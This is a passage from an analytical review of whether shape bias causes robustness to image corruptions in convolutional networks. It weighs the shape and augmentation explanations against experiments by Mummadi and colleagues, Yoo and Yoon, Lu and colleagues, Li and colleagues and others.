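Variety alone does not guarantee robustness. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, give a mathematical argument for why altered images should include some very close to the original. A small change to an image affects the output in the same way as some small change to the network's weights. If training keeps the error low on all slightly altered versions of an image, the error should therefore also stay low when the weights change slightly. Earlier theory connects this property, called a flat minimum, to better performance on images unlike the training set. The result is a bound that holds with high probability:

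$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{T}}<\hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{T})+\text{complexity term}$$

The left side is the error on shifted images $\mathcal{T}$, such as snowy ones. The first term on the right is the error on the augmented training images. The second term measures how much the shifted images differ from ordinary ones, and augmentation does not change it. The third term shrinks as augmentation covers a wider region around each original image. The bound has no term for shape, so if the argument is right, augmentation can improve robustness without changing shape bias.

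However, Yoo and Yoon found that StyleAug, another method that randomizes the style of training images, raised the error score on ImageNet-C from 69.4 to 75.5. DeepAugment lowered it to 56.7, but slightly increased errors on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yoo and Yoon attribute these failures to too few altered images close to the originals. On ImageNet, about 3.1% of DeepAugment's images fell within a set distance of the original, compared with 0.08% of StyleAug's.

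Closeness to the original photographs can't be the whole explanation. Images in Stylized-ImageNet are presumably far from the photographs they came from, yet joint training on them reduces errors. AugMix also produces more images near the originals than PixMix, a method that blends other pictures into each photograph, but PixMix did better on all six corruption benchmarks in the same study. Part of the difficulty is that Yoo and Yoon measure the distance to one particular photograph, while Mummadi and colleagues mean closeness to natural images in general, which is harder to measure. Without a measure of this general closeness, it is hard to use the augmentation explanation to predict which kinds of variety will help.

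### Two causal diagrams and a mixture

Let $V$ stand for style variation in the training images, $S$ for reliance on shape and $R$ for robustness. An arrow means that changing the first thing changes the second. The shape explanation puts the three in a chain, while in the augmentation explanation style variation affects the other two separately:

$$\text{Shape: } V\rightarrow S\rightarrow R\qquad\qquad\text{Augmentation: } S\leftarrow V\rightarrow R$$

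Both could also be partly right. In the mixed case, style variation improves robustness directly and also through greater reliance on shape. A simple equation covers all three possibilities:

$$\Delta R=b\,\Delta S+c\,V$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the change in mean corruption accuracy (mCA), $\Delta S$ is the change in shape bias, and $V$ is 1 with stylized images and 0 without. $b$ is the effect of each point of shape bias, and $c$ is the direct effect of style variation. In the shape explanation $c$ is zero, in the augmentation explanation $b$ is zero, and in the mixed case both are positive.

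Joint training on stylized images and photographs raised shape bias by 14.4 points and mCA by 6.0 points. This single comparison can't determine both $b$ and $c$. The shape explanation fits the figures with $b=0.42$, since 0.42 × 14.4 is about 6.0, and the augmentation explanation fits them equally well with $c=6.0$. A mixture with $b=0.2$ and $c=3.1$ also fits, with shape contributing 2.9 points and style variation contributing the rest.

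Testing more networks does not do much to show that shape bias causes robustness if augmentation changes both. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that augmentation affects shape bias much more than network type or training objective does. In a large collection of networks, those with high shape bias will therefore often be those trained with heavy augmentation, so shape bias would correlate with robustness even if it had no effect on it.

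Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training and, excluding those trained against adversarial attacks, found no significant correlation between shape bias and robustness. This does not settle the question either, because networks with higher shape bias also tended to have lower clean accuracy, which could hide a benefit of shape bias. One network, trained with PixMix, was much more accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary one (51.9% against 41.1%) with almost the same shape bias (23% against 21%). A network can therefore become robust without much shape bias, but stylization may improve robustness for a different reason than PixMix does.

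### What each explanation predicts

To separate the explanations, we need experiments that change shape bias and style variation independently. One experiment could raise shape bias without varying style, and another could keep the style variation but return shape bias to its ordinary level. The table shows what the equation predicts for each, using the figures for joint training and a shape-bias change of 14.4 points.

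| Explanation | Higher shape bias, no style variation | Style variation, ordinary shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Full gain (+6.0 points) | No gain |
| Augmentation | No gain | Full gain (+6.0 points) |
| Mixed, with $b=0.2$ | Partial gain (+2.9 points) | Partial gain (+3.1 points) |

The mixed explanation is the hardest to rule out. If shape contributes only half a point, an experiment could easily miss it, so a null result can put an upper limit on shape's effect but can't show that it is zero. The equation also assumes that the two effects add up. If shape helped only when the training images were also varied, raising shape bias alone would not improve robustness, and we might wrongly conclude that shape doesn't matter.

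It is also difficult in practice to change shape bias alone. Training that raises it may also remove colour or reduce clean accuracy, and either could cancel a real benefit from shape bias. Lowering it is difficult too, because a network with a low score may still be able to use shape. Mummadi and colleagues tried both kinds of experiment. They used edge maps to raise shape bias without paintings, and blended photographs with stylized edge maps to vary style while keeping natural texture.

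## Raising shape bias without varying style

An edge map keeps the outlines in a photograph and removes colour and textures such as fur and brickwork, so a network trained on edge maps can learn from little except shape. If the shape explanation is right, networks trained on edge maps should make fewer errors on corrupted images than networks trained on photographs.

### The edge-map experiment

To test this, Mummadi and colleagues randomly chose 20 ImageNet classes, with 25,784 training images and 1,000 validation images. They ran each photograph through RCF, a network trained to detect edges, which gave every pixel a value between 0 and 255. They then turned each pixel black or white, using a cutoff of 128, and copied the result into the red, green and blue channels so that an ordinary classifier could take it as input.

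The classifier was ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and it trained in two stages. For 75 passes over the data, it saw only edge maps. For another 75, each batch held 128 edge maps and 128 photographs, and the first convolutional layer stayed fixed, because this preserved more of the shape bias. Edge maps look so unlike photographs that giving both equal importance lowered accuracy on photographs. The edge maps therefore counted for only a hundredth as much in the training loss:

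$$L=L_{\text{photographs}}+0.01\,L_{\text{edge maps}}$$

A larger weight preserved more shape bias but reduced clean accuracy. The comparison networks were trained on other kinds of images in the same two stages, except the network trained only on photographs, which was trained in one stage of 100 passes. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so clean accuracy can't explain differences between them on corrupted images.

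Mummadi and colleagues also introduced *style randomization*, which makes texture less useful to the network even when it is looking at photographs. It works like AdaIN, but with random numbers in place of a painting's statistics. In the same notation as before, a feature map $x$ becomes

$$s\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+m,\qquad s\sim U(0.1,1),\quad m\sim U(-1,1)$$

where $s$ is the random standard deviation, $m$ is the random mean, and $U$ means that every value in the range is equally likely. If the random standard deviation is 0.5 and the random mean is 0.3, the values 3, 9, 11 and 17 from the earlier AdaIN example become −0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The next time the network sees the same photograph, the random numbers will be different, so it can't rely on the averages and spreads that carry style. The network applies this before each of its four blocks of layers, and only to photographs.

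The table shows the answers on 100 cue-conflict images and the mean corruption accuracy (mCA). The shape-bias column follows from the two counts.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | mCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
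| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and cut texture answers by more than half, but mCA was 2.7 points lower than with photographs. Stylized photographs raised shape bias by 72 points and mCA by 13.0. If the higher shape bias caused that whole gain, each point of shape bias added about 0.18 points of mCA, and the 53-point increase from edge maps should have added about 9.6. If the gain depends on the number of shape answers instead, edge maps should have added nearly 20 points.

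Mummadi and colleagues put more emphasis on another comparison, in which the edge-map network has a stronger shape bias than the stylized one but is much less robust. Its shape bias is stronger when measured by the number of shape answers (46 against 34), but not by the ratio, which favors the stylized network because it almost never answers with the texture. A defender of the shape explanation could argue that avoiding texture makes a network robust, since the most robust network in the table also avoids texture best. This defense only partly works, because edge maps reduced texture answers from 39 to 15 without making the network more robust.

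### Which networks used style randomization

The networks in this table did not all use style randomization. The photograph network's 11 shape answers and 39 texture answers match those of a photograph network without it. In a separate comparison where every network used it, the photograph network gave 18 shape answers and 20 texture answers. The counts for edge maps and stylized edge maps match networks that used style randomization. The other two rows differ slightly from the separate comparison (34 shape answers instead of 32, and 62 instead of 58), so it is unclear whether those networks used it.

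This matters because randomizing feature statistics is a form of style variation, so the edge-map network doesn't isolate shape bias. The flaw probably biases the comparison towards the shape explanation, though. The edge-map network had extra shape bias plus any benefit from style randomization, and it still did no better than a photograph network that had neither. The conclusion would be in doubt only if style randomization reduces robustness. A corruption score for photographs with style randomization would show whether it does, but the table doesn't include one.

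Style randomization also accounts for part of the edge-map network's lead in shape answers. The counts below are for the 400 cue-conflict images whose shape category is among the 20 classes.

| Training images | Without style randomization | With style randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 63 | 86 |
| Stylized photographs | 144 | 156 |
| Edge maps | 155 | 193 |

Without style randomization, edge maps produced only slightly more shape answers than stylized photographs did. The difference between edge maps and ordinary photographs was large with or without style randomization.

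### Separating the effect of style from the effect of edges

Four of the networks form a two-by-two comparison, with photographs or edge maps as the content, and with or without painting styles, although Mummadi and colleagues don't arrange their results this way. The entries are mCA, and the differences are calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Content | No painting styles | Painting styles | Effect of style |
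|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 64.7% | 77.6% | +13.0 |
| Edge maps | 62.0% | 71.8% | +9.8 |
| Effect of replacing photographs with edges | −2.7 | −5.8 | |

Adding style raises accuracy with either photographs or edge maps, and replacing photographs with edge maps lowers it with or without style. This is close to what the augmentation explanation predicts. However, stylized photographs had full weight in the second stage of training, while stylized edge maps had a weight of 0.01, so some of the 5.8-point loss could come from that difference.

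The 9.8-point gain doesn't have this problem, since plain and stylized edge maps had the same small weight. The network trained on stylized edge maps was still much more robust after going through the same second stage, which was dominated by photographs. This counters a possible objection to the main result, that plain edge maps did make the network robust in the first stage but the second stage undid the benefit.

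Colour is a harder confound to dismiss. Edge maps are black and white, and the filters in the edge-map network's first layer were colourless. Because that layer stayed fixed in the second stage, the network probably worked from something close to a greyscale picture. Stylized edge maps add colour as well as style. If losing colour makes a network less robust, that loss could hide a benefit from shape. Training the photograph network on greyscale images would be a simple check.

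### More classes and other networks

Mummadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 classes and with four other networks. One of these was a ResNet-18 with batch normalization, a more common way of rescaling feature maps than the group normalization in the original experiment. Each cell gives mCA, with the number of shape answers in parentheses, out of 880 for the 200-class test and 400 for the others.

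| Network | Photographs | Stylized | Edge maps | Edge maps, then stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 200 classes | 35.8% (90) | 52.4% (273) | not tested | 47.7% (337) |
| ResNet-18, batch normalization | 57.8% (58) | 72.9% (151) | 50.8% (128) | 67.5% (169) |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0% (65) | 78.2% (141) | 52.2% (164) | 72.3% (209) |
| DenseNet-121 | 62.7% (55) | 80.3% (154) | 60.2% (167) | 77.7% (219) |
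| MobileNetV2 | 56.5% (90) | 72.2% (189) | 56.0% (160) | 69.0% (212) |

Edge maps never improved on photographs. The losses range from half a point with MobileNetV2 to 7 points with the batch-normalized ResNet-18. They are smallest in the DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 experiments, which are also the fairest comparisons because they used style randomization, apparently for the photograph networks too. With only 1,000 validation images, sampling error can be as much as about 1.5 points for a single network, so a loss of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence that edge maps do harm. The evidence that they don't help is much better, because edge maps helped none of the five networks tested on 20 classes, whereas the shape explanation predicts a large gain.

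In every row, training on edge maps first and stylized photographs second gave the most shape answers, but mCA was 2.6 to 5.9 points lower than when training used stylized photographs throughout. Mummadi and colleagues take this as further evidence that shape bias and robustness are separate. However, this network spent only 75 passes on stylized images, while the stylized network spent 150. We would expect lower robustness if exposure to style is the cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra shape bias. This is also the only edge-map result for 200 classes, so the direct comparison of edge maps with photographs is available only for 20 classes.

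### Whether edge maps are a fair test of shape

The 100 cue-conflict images cover just five categories, with 20 images each. A count of 46 out of 100 has a standard error of about 5, so chance could explain much of the difference between 46 and 34 shape answers, but could not plausibly explain the difference between 46 and 11, which matters more for the argument.

A more interesting objection is that edges are fragile. Noise breaks up real outlines and creates false ones, so a network that learned shape from clean edge maps might fail on noisy images even if a better grasp of overall form would have protected it. The results for single corruptions don't fit this very well:

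| Corruption | Photographs | Edge maps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3% | 67.8% | +6.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 44.5% | +1.5 |
| Frost | 66.6% | 61.0% | −5.6 |
| Pixelation | 78.5% | 70.9% | −7.6 |

The edge-map network did better on noise, where the objection implies it should do worst. It did worse on frost and pixelation, perhaps because ice crystals and square blocks add sharp false outlines. Relying on edges may therefore help with some corruptions and hurt with others, which an average over 15 corruptions would hide. This is weaker than the original claim that shape protects against corruption in general.

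*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* raises a related complaint, that an edge map can't convey meaningful shape when something partly covers the object. The paper also criticizes the experiment for testing only a few corruptions, but this seems mistaken, since the mCA figures average all 15.

The choice of classes could also matter. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues trained networks on images that carried only shape (edge maps, or maps of how much each patch stands out from its surroundings) or only texture (shuffled patches), and tested them on corrupted images of the same kind. Accuracy on artifacts such as tools and furniture was 33% with shape and 20% with texture, while accuracy on animals was 24% with shape and 26% with texture. Ten of the 20 classes in the edge-map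 experiment are animals, so a set of artifacts only might have supported the shape explanation more. Even so, a large benefit for the other ten classes would probably have shown up in the average.

Two methods that use edges did improve robustness. In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) gave the network an edge map as an extra input channel and recomputed it from the corrupted image at test time. He reports better accuracy on motion blur, impulse noise and JPEG compression than for networks trained on colour images alone. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because Borji's network received the outlines as input, whereas the earlier edge-map network had to find them itself.

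The other method, ELEAS, blends a faint edge map with a scrambled photograph. It lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) by 16.5 points. In *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*, Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) found that training a network with ELEAS raised its accuracy on edge drawings from 13.8% to 35.6%, but its accuracy on solid silhouettes stayed at 54.4%. ELEAS seems to have taught this network to use edges more than overall shape.

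Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on equal blends of each photograph and its edge map. mCA rose from 62.7% to 65.0% with DenseNet-121 and from 56.5% to 60.3% with MobileNetV2. Shape answers barely changed for MobileNetV2 (90 to 94) and rose modestly for DenseNet-121 (55 to 69). Training on edge maps alone produced far more shape answers but no gain in robustness. In these experiments, robustness was associated with altered images that still contained natural texture, not with the number of shape answers. This helps explain why ELEAS, whose blends also contain natural texture, works and edge maps alone don't.

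### Learning shape from an event camera

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, raised shape bias using an event camera, a sensor whose pixels record only changes in brightness, rather than by training the classifier on edge maps or stylized pictures. An event camera responds mostly where brightness changes sharply, such as at outlines, and little to smooth, static regions. A large dataset of event recordings already existed, made by displaying the ImageNet photographs on a monitor and filming them with an event camera.

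Their method is knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher was a 34-layer network trained on the event recordings. The student had the same number of layers but saw ordinary photographs, and it learned from both the correct labels and the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each class:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{labels}}+\alpha T^2 L_{\text{teacher}},\qquad \alpha=0.2,\ T=3$$

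The temperature $T$ evens out the probabilities, so that the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher gave relatively high probability. With these settings, the loss term for the labels has a coefficient of 0.8 and the term for the teacher has a coefficient of 1.8.

The student's shape bias rose from 21.2% to 37.5%. With a teacher trained on ordinary photographs instead, it was 21.4%, so distillation alone did not cause the rise.

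The student did not become more robust to corruptions in general. The ImageNet-C results differ by type of damage:

| Corruption | Event-distilled network compared with the ordinary one |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression, fog | Better throughout |
| Blur | Little advantage, sometimes worse at high severities |
| Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise | About the same or worse |
| Pixelation, contrast, elastic distortion | Better at low severities, worse at high ones |

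Clean accuracy also fell, from 73.9% to 69.7%, which lowers accuracy on corrupted images and could hide a modest benefit. Still, the result for noise fits poorly with the shape explanation. Joint training on stylized images and photographs gave a ResNet-50 almost the same shape bias, 36.6%, and lowered its corruption error on noise by 14 points. The two shape bias scores come from different networks and research groups, so they are only roughly comparable. But if a shape bias of about 37% were enough to produce that improvement, some of it should have appeared here.

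Kihara and colleagues think the student fails on noise because it relies on edges. Gaussian noise contains coarse and medium-scale variation as well as fine grain, and outlines are visible mainly at those larger scales. To check this, they added noise only at the finest scale. The student classified 57.5% of these images correctly, compared with 44.3% for the ordinary network. It apparently ignores fine grain but has trouble with noise at the scale of the outlines. This explanation is plausible. Stylized training helps with ordinary noise, so the explanation makes it harder to attribute that benefit to shape bias.

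They also ran a control with a teacher trained on edge maps from the Canny detector, a standard algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness. The student's shape bias rose only to 27.0%, and its accuracy on the finest-scale noise fell to 35.6%, well below the ordinary network's. This student has no ImageNet-C scores, so it can't be compared directly with the edge-map network of Mummadi and colleagues, but it is another case of edges adding some shape bias without adding robustness to noise.

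Another teacher learned from the differences between two slightly shifted copies of each photograph. The finest-scale noise lowered its student's accuracy by only 10.7 points, compared with 29.6 for the ordinary network. But the student recognized fewer sketches than the ordinary network (20.5% against 23.7%), which suggests that it was no better at using outlines. Resistance to fine noise can apparently improve even when a network doesn't use shape any better.

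### Networks trained to favour shape or texture

Qiu and colleagues compared how shape-trained and texture-trained networks perform on each corruption. They trained two ResNet-50s on 128 ImageNet classes, half of them animals and half artifacts. For the shape-trained network, they replaced each training image, with 50% probability, by its Canny edge map or by a map of how much each patch stands out. For the texture-trained network, they replaced images equally often by versions cut into 4×4, 8×8 or 16×16 patches and shuffled.

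They then ran a similar experiment with AugMix, which combines simple image operations. They trained one network with only the four operations that change colours and tones, which should make texture a less reliable cue. They trained another with only the five that shift, slant or rotate the image, which should make shape less reliable, and a third with all nine. The table shows each network's average accuracy, in percent, for each group of corruptions.

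| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and patch-difference maps | 30.0 | 42.2 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 46.8 |
| Shuffled patches | 20.1 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| AugMix, colour operations | 52.0 | 48.7 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 58.1 |
| AugMix, spatial operations | 40.4 | 59.2 | 58.2 | 60.2 | 55.4 |
| AugMix, all operations | 55.8 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 61.5 |

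(For the top two rows, Qiu and colleagues list slightly lower overall averages, 45.6 and 41.3, than their individual figures give.)

The shape-trained network was better overall, and by about 10 points on noise and on weather, but the texture-trained network was better on all four blurs and on elastic distortion. This experiment used no paintings, yet its results follow the same pattern as those of InfoDrop and of training on stylized images alone, which both helped with noise and hurt with blur. It is among the experiments without style variation that are more favourable to a limited version of the shape explanation.

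It doesn't show that shape training makes a network more robust than ordinary training, because neither the table nor the comparison behind it includes a network trained on unaltered photographs. The shape-trained network could be ahead only because training on shuffled patches harms the texture-trained one. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that blurred images may be closer to the texture-trained network's training data, which would be an effect of augmentation. The AugMix results also tend to favour augmentation. Using all nine operations gave the best accuracy on noise, better than the colour operations alone, even though five of the nine were supposed to make the network rely less on shape.

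*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* covers many more kinds of training. A separate ResNet-50 was trained on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, including blur, noise, rotation, brightness changes and simulated weather. The robustness tests were split into a "Noise" group, which consists of digital degradations such as noise and blur, and a "Style" group, which includes sketches, silhouettes and stylized images. As shape bias rose across the 39 networks, accuracy usually rose on the Style group but fell on the Noise group.

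The falling trend contradicts a general rule that more shape bias means more robustness, but it is weak evidence about cause. The trend is a smooth curve fitted to scattered points, and the augmentations changed much more than shape bias. Some may have increased shape bias while making the network a worse classifier. Clean accuracy did vary. The network trained with one form of grid distortion scored 5.7 points higher on the Noise group than the network without augmentation, but its clean accuracy was also 5.9 points higher. Scores on the Style group rise partly because that group includes the cue-conflict images used to calculate the shape-bias score.

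### Training that imitates the development of human sight

The strongest counterexample is *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, by Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025). They trained networks on images that change during training roughly as human sight does between birth and age 25. Early images are blurred, nearly colourless and low in detail, and gradually become clear. To imitate an infant's poor sensitivity to contrast, the method breaks each image into spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine, and deletes those weaker than a threshold, which falls as the simulated age rises.

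On a dataset of 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. At 70% shape bias, clean accuracy was 2 points higher than with ordinary training. Lu and colleagues ran their main corruption tests with an intermediate setting, which raised shape bias to 83% and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. At high severities, this network was about twice as accurate as the ordinarily trained one on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression.

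Shape bias and robustness also rose together when the three parts of the method were tested separately. Reduced contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three parts in the same experiment. Of the three parts, it also improved robustness to the widest range of corruptions. Blur and reduced colour helped mainly with some kinds of blur and JPEG compression, and hardly at all with noise or weather.

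We would expect this result if shape bias were the cause, and the method uses no paintings. But it changes the training images a great deal. A network trained on blurred images should cope better with blur whether or not it relies on shape. Deleting weak frequencies teaches a network to manage without faint detail, which noise hides most easily. The results therefore show that style transfer isn't necessary for a large gain in both shape bias and robustness, but they don't show that the shape bias produced the robustness.

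Lu and colleagues trained a control network that could help answer this. It saw the same levels of blur, contrast and colour, but in random order instead of by age, and its shape bias was markedly lower. They describe this comparison only for shape bias, not for errors on corrupted images. Both networks saw the same range of alterations, so if the one with more shape bias also made fewer errors on corrupted images, variety alone could not explain the difference. The test would still be imperfect, because only the network trained in order of age finishes on clear images.

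## Varying style while shape bias stays low

The opposite experiment keeps the style variation and tries to stop shape bias from rising, to test whether the robustness gain remains. This is difficult because repainting a photograph destroys its natural texture, which pushes a network towards shape. Mummadi and colleagues got around this by restoring the natural texture.

### Blending photographs with stylized edge maps

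They took an edge map repainted in the style of a random painting and averaged it, pixel by pixel, with the photograph:

$$I_{\text{blend}}=(1-\alpha)\,I_{\text{stylized edges}}+\alpha\,I_{\text{photograph}},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The blend averages the stylized edge map and the photograph, so brightnesses of 200 and 100 become 150. A cat's fur is still visible in the blend, so a network can use it, but the colours and brushwork over it vary between images. The network trained first on blends alone and then on blends and photographs together, in the same two stages as the edge-map networks.

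| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | mCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Blends | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on the blends gave the highest mean corruption accuracy (mCA) of the six kinds of training, and fewer shape answers than any other kind except training on photographs. But 22 shape answers is still twice as many as ordinary training gives, and the shape bias, measured as a ratio, nearly triples. The network therefore became robust with less shape bias than the other stylized networks, though its shape bias still rose. The differences between the blends and the stylized photographs are also small for the size of the tests. The gap between 22 and 34 shape answers is about two standard errors with 100 cue-conflict images, and the 1.3-point gap in mCA is within the sampling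 error for 1,000 validation images, so it is safer to call the two networks about equally robust.

The rise in shape bias can explain only about half of the blends' robustness gain, even if we credit shape with everything that stylized photographs achieved. Stylized photographs added 23 shape answers and 13.0 points of mCA, or about 0.56 points per answer. At that rate, the 11 extra shape answers from the blends should have added 6.2 points, or 7.3 if we use the ratio instead, but the gain was 14.3.

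With two stylized networks, we can also solve the earlier equation, $\Delta R=b\,\Delta S+c\,V$, for both unknowns:

$$72.4\,b+c=13.0,\qquad 40.9\,b+c=14.3$$

This gives $b\approx-0.04$ and $c\approx16$, so the robustness gain comes entirely from style variation rather than shape bias. The edge-map network, which was trained without painting styles, gives a separate estimate of $b\approx-0.05$. For $b$ to be 0.18, as the shape explanation requires here, the network trained on stylized photographs would have to be 5.7 points more robust than the one trained on blends, but it is slightly less robust.

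The calculation assumes that the two kinds of training differ only in how much shape bias they produce, but blends also keep natural texture. If natural texture in the training images helps a network classify corrupted photographs, it could make up for a benefit lost through lower shape bias, and $b$ would come out too low.

### Changing the weight of the photograph

Mummadi and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ over 13 values from 0 to 1. At 0 the network trains on stylized edge maps alone, and at 1 on photographs alone. Corruption accuracy was best with a balanced mixture and fell towards both ends. The shape explanation would lead us to expect the best result at or near $\alpha=0$, since stylized edge maps produced 55 shape answers out of 100. The augmentation explanation fits better, because images near one end have little natural texture and images near the other have little variety. (Part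 of the drop near 0 could have a duller cause. Stylized edge maps had only a hundredth of the weight of photographs in the second stage of training, while the blends apparently counted in full.)

The sweep covers only accuracy on corrupted images. Cue-conflict scores for the same 13 settings would have shown how shape bias and robustness change as a single number varies. That would be better evidence than comparing six quite different training sets.

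### Recognizing edge maps

The blend network has a lower shape bias than the stylized network, but it may be able to use shape just as well. When Mummadi and colleagues tested their 18-layer networks on edge maps of the validation images, the blend network classified 47.8% correctly and the stylized network 48.6%, compared with 18.5% for the network trained on photographs. The shape explanation could therefore still account for the two networks' equal robustness if robustness depends on the ability to use shape rather than the preference for it.

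That version does not easily explain the result for the edge-map network, however, which recognized 77.9% of the edge maps, the highest score of the five networks tested, but was less robust than the network trained on photographs. Performance on edge maps also tends to overstate the blend network's ability, since half of every blend was a stylized edge map.

### The correlation over six networks

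Mummadi and colleagues conclude that there is no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness. They don't give a correlation coefficient, but their table has enough data to calculate one. The networks average 38.3 shape answers and 71.11% mCA, and the table below lists the product of each network's deviations from these two means.

| Training images | Shape answers | mCA | Deviation, shape | Deviation, mCA | Product |
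|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 64.69% | −27.3 | −6.42 | 175.5 |
| Blends | 22 | 78.96% | −16.3 | +7.85 | −128.2 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.64% | −4.3 | +6.53 | −28.3 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.01% | +7.7 | −9.10 | −69.8 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 71.81% | +16.7 | +0.70 | 11.7 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 71.55% | +23.7 | +0.44 | 10.4 |

The products add up to −28.7. Dividing by the square root of the two sums of squared deviations gives the correlation:

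$$r=\frac{-28.7}{\sqrt{1929\times229.0}}\approx-0.04$$

With only six networks, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and +0.8 could plausibly produce this null result. The result also depends on the measure. The correlation is +0.41 when the shape-bias ratio replaces the number of shape answers, and −0.58 when the number of texture answers does. None of the three correlations is distinguishable from zero. If anything, robustness is more closely associated with giving fewer texture answers than with giving more shape answers, as we would expect if varied styles teach a network to rely less on fine texture.

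### Other architectures

The same comparison on four other networks used 400 cue-conflict images, so the differences in shape answers are more reliable. The table gives gains over the network trained on photographs.

| Network | mCA gain, stylized photographs | mCA gain, blends | Extra shape answers, stylized photographs | Extra shape answers, blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch normalization | +15.1 | +14.2 | 93 | 33 |
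| ResNet-50 | +20.2 | +20.1 | 76 | 37 |
| DenseNet-121 | +17.6 | +16.3 | 99 | 63 |
| MobileNetV2 | +15.7 | +13.5 | 99 | 48 |

The blends match stylized photographs on ResNet-50 and trail them by 0.9 to 2.2 points on the other networks, so their narrow lead on the original network did not repeat. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a compact network like MobileNetV2 benefits more from the stronger alterations in stylized photographs. That may be right, but the explanation came after the result. More importantly, the blends kept at least 86% of the robustness gain on every network, while producing between about a third and two thirds of the extra shape answers.

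Two of these experiments include a control that blends photographs with plain edge maps. Repainting the edge maps before blending raised mCA by another 14.0 points with DenseNet-121 and 9.7 with MobileNetV2. This extra gain clearly comes from style, but repainting also raised the number of shape answers, from 69 to 118 and from 94 to 138 respectively, so even this comparison doesn't hold shape bias constant.

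Patch shuffling gives a different result. On images shuffled in a 4×4 grid, the DenseNet-121 trained on blends classified 51.7% correctly, compared with 37.9% for the one trained on photographs. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 31.6% and 27.5%. Higher accuracy on shuffled images counts as less reliance on shape, so by this test the blend networks relied on shape less than the photograph networks while being 16 and 13 points more robust. The experiment was meant to look for this combination, but here it may be due to style randomization, which sharply lowers accuracy on shuffled images. The photograph networks seem to have used it throughout training, while the blend networks used it only on the photographs in the second stage. With ResNet-50 and the batch-normalized ResNet-18, where the photograph networks apparently did without it, the blend networks had the lower accuracy on shuffled images.

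### The same images with different labels

A neater way to change shape bias is to leave the images alone and change their labels. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, made conflict images from pairs of ordinary training photographs, for example a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. They used AdaIN at half strength and generated new images throughout training. They could then label the image "chimpanzee", "lemon", or a mixture of the two:

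$$\tilde y=\gamma\,y_{\text{shape}}+(1-\gamma)\,y_{\text{texture}}$$

The value of $\gamma$ ranges from 0, where only texture counts, to 1, where only shape counts. The paper's preferred method used $\gamma=0.8$. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs.

Training on mixed labels lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 75.0 to 67.5 in Li and colleagues' tests. Averaging the predictions of the shape-labelled and texture-labelled networks gave 68.6, but Li and colleagues don't report an mCE for either network alone. Gavrikov and Keuper later tested all three networks. Their accuracy figures average 19 corruptions, the usual 15 and the four extra ones, which makes them slightly higher than the 15-corruption mCA.

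| Labels on the conflict images | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict images | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 54.0% |
| Texture | 20% | 75.3% | 41.8% | 55.6% |
| Shape | 28% | 76.2% | 47.6% | 62.5% |
| Both | 26% | 76.9% | 48.3% | 62.8% |

All three networks were trained on the same kind of conflict images, but only the two whose labels depended on shape became much more robust. This is among the better results for the shape explanation, and it rules out the simplest version of the augmentation explanation, that training on strange-looking images is enough.

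This doesn't rule out the version of the data augmentation explanation that Mummadi and colleagues defend, in which a network learns to ignore whatever changes while the label stays the same. A network trained on shape labels learns to ignore changes in surface appearance, like those that noise and frost cause. With texture labels, it learns to ignore changes in layout, which few corruptions cause. Both explanations therefore predict that texture labels will barely improve robustness.

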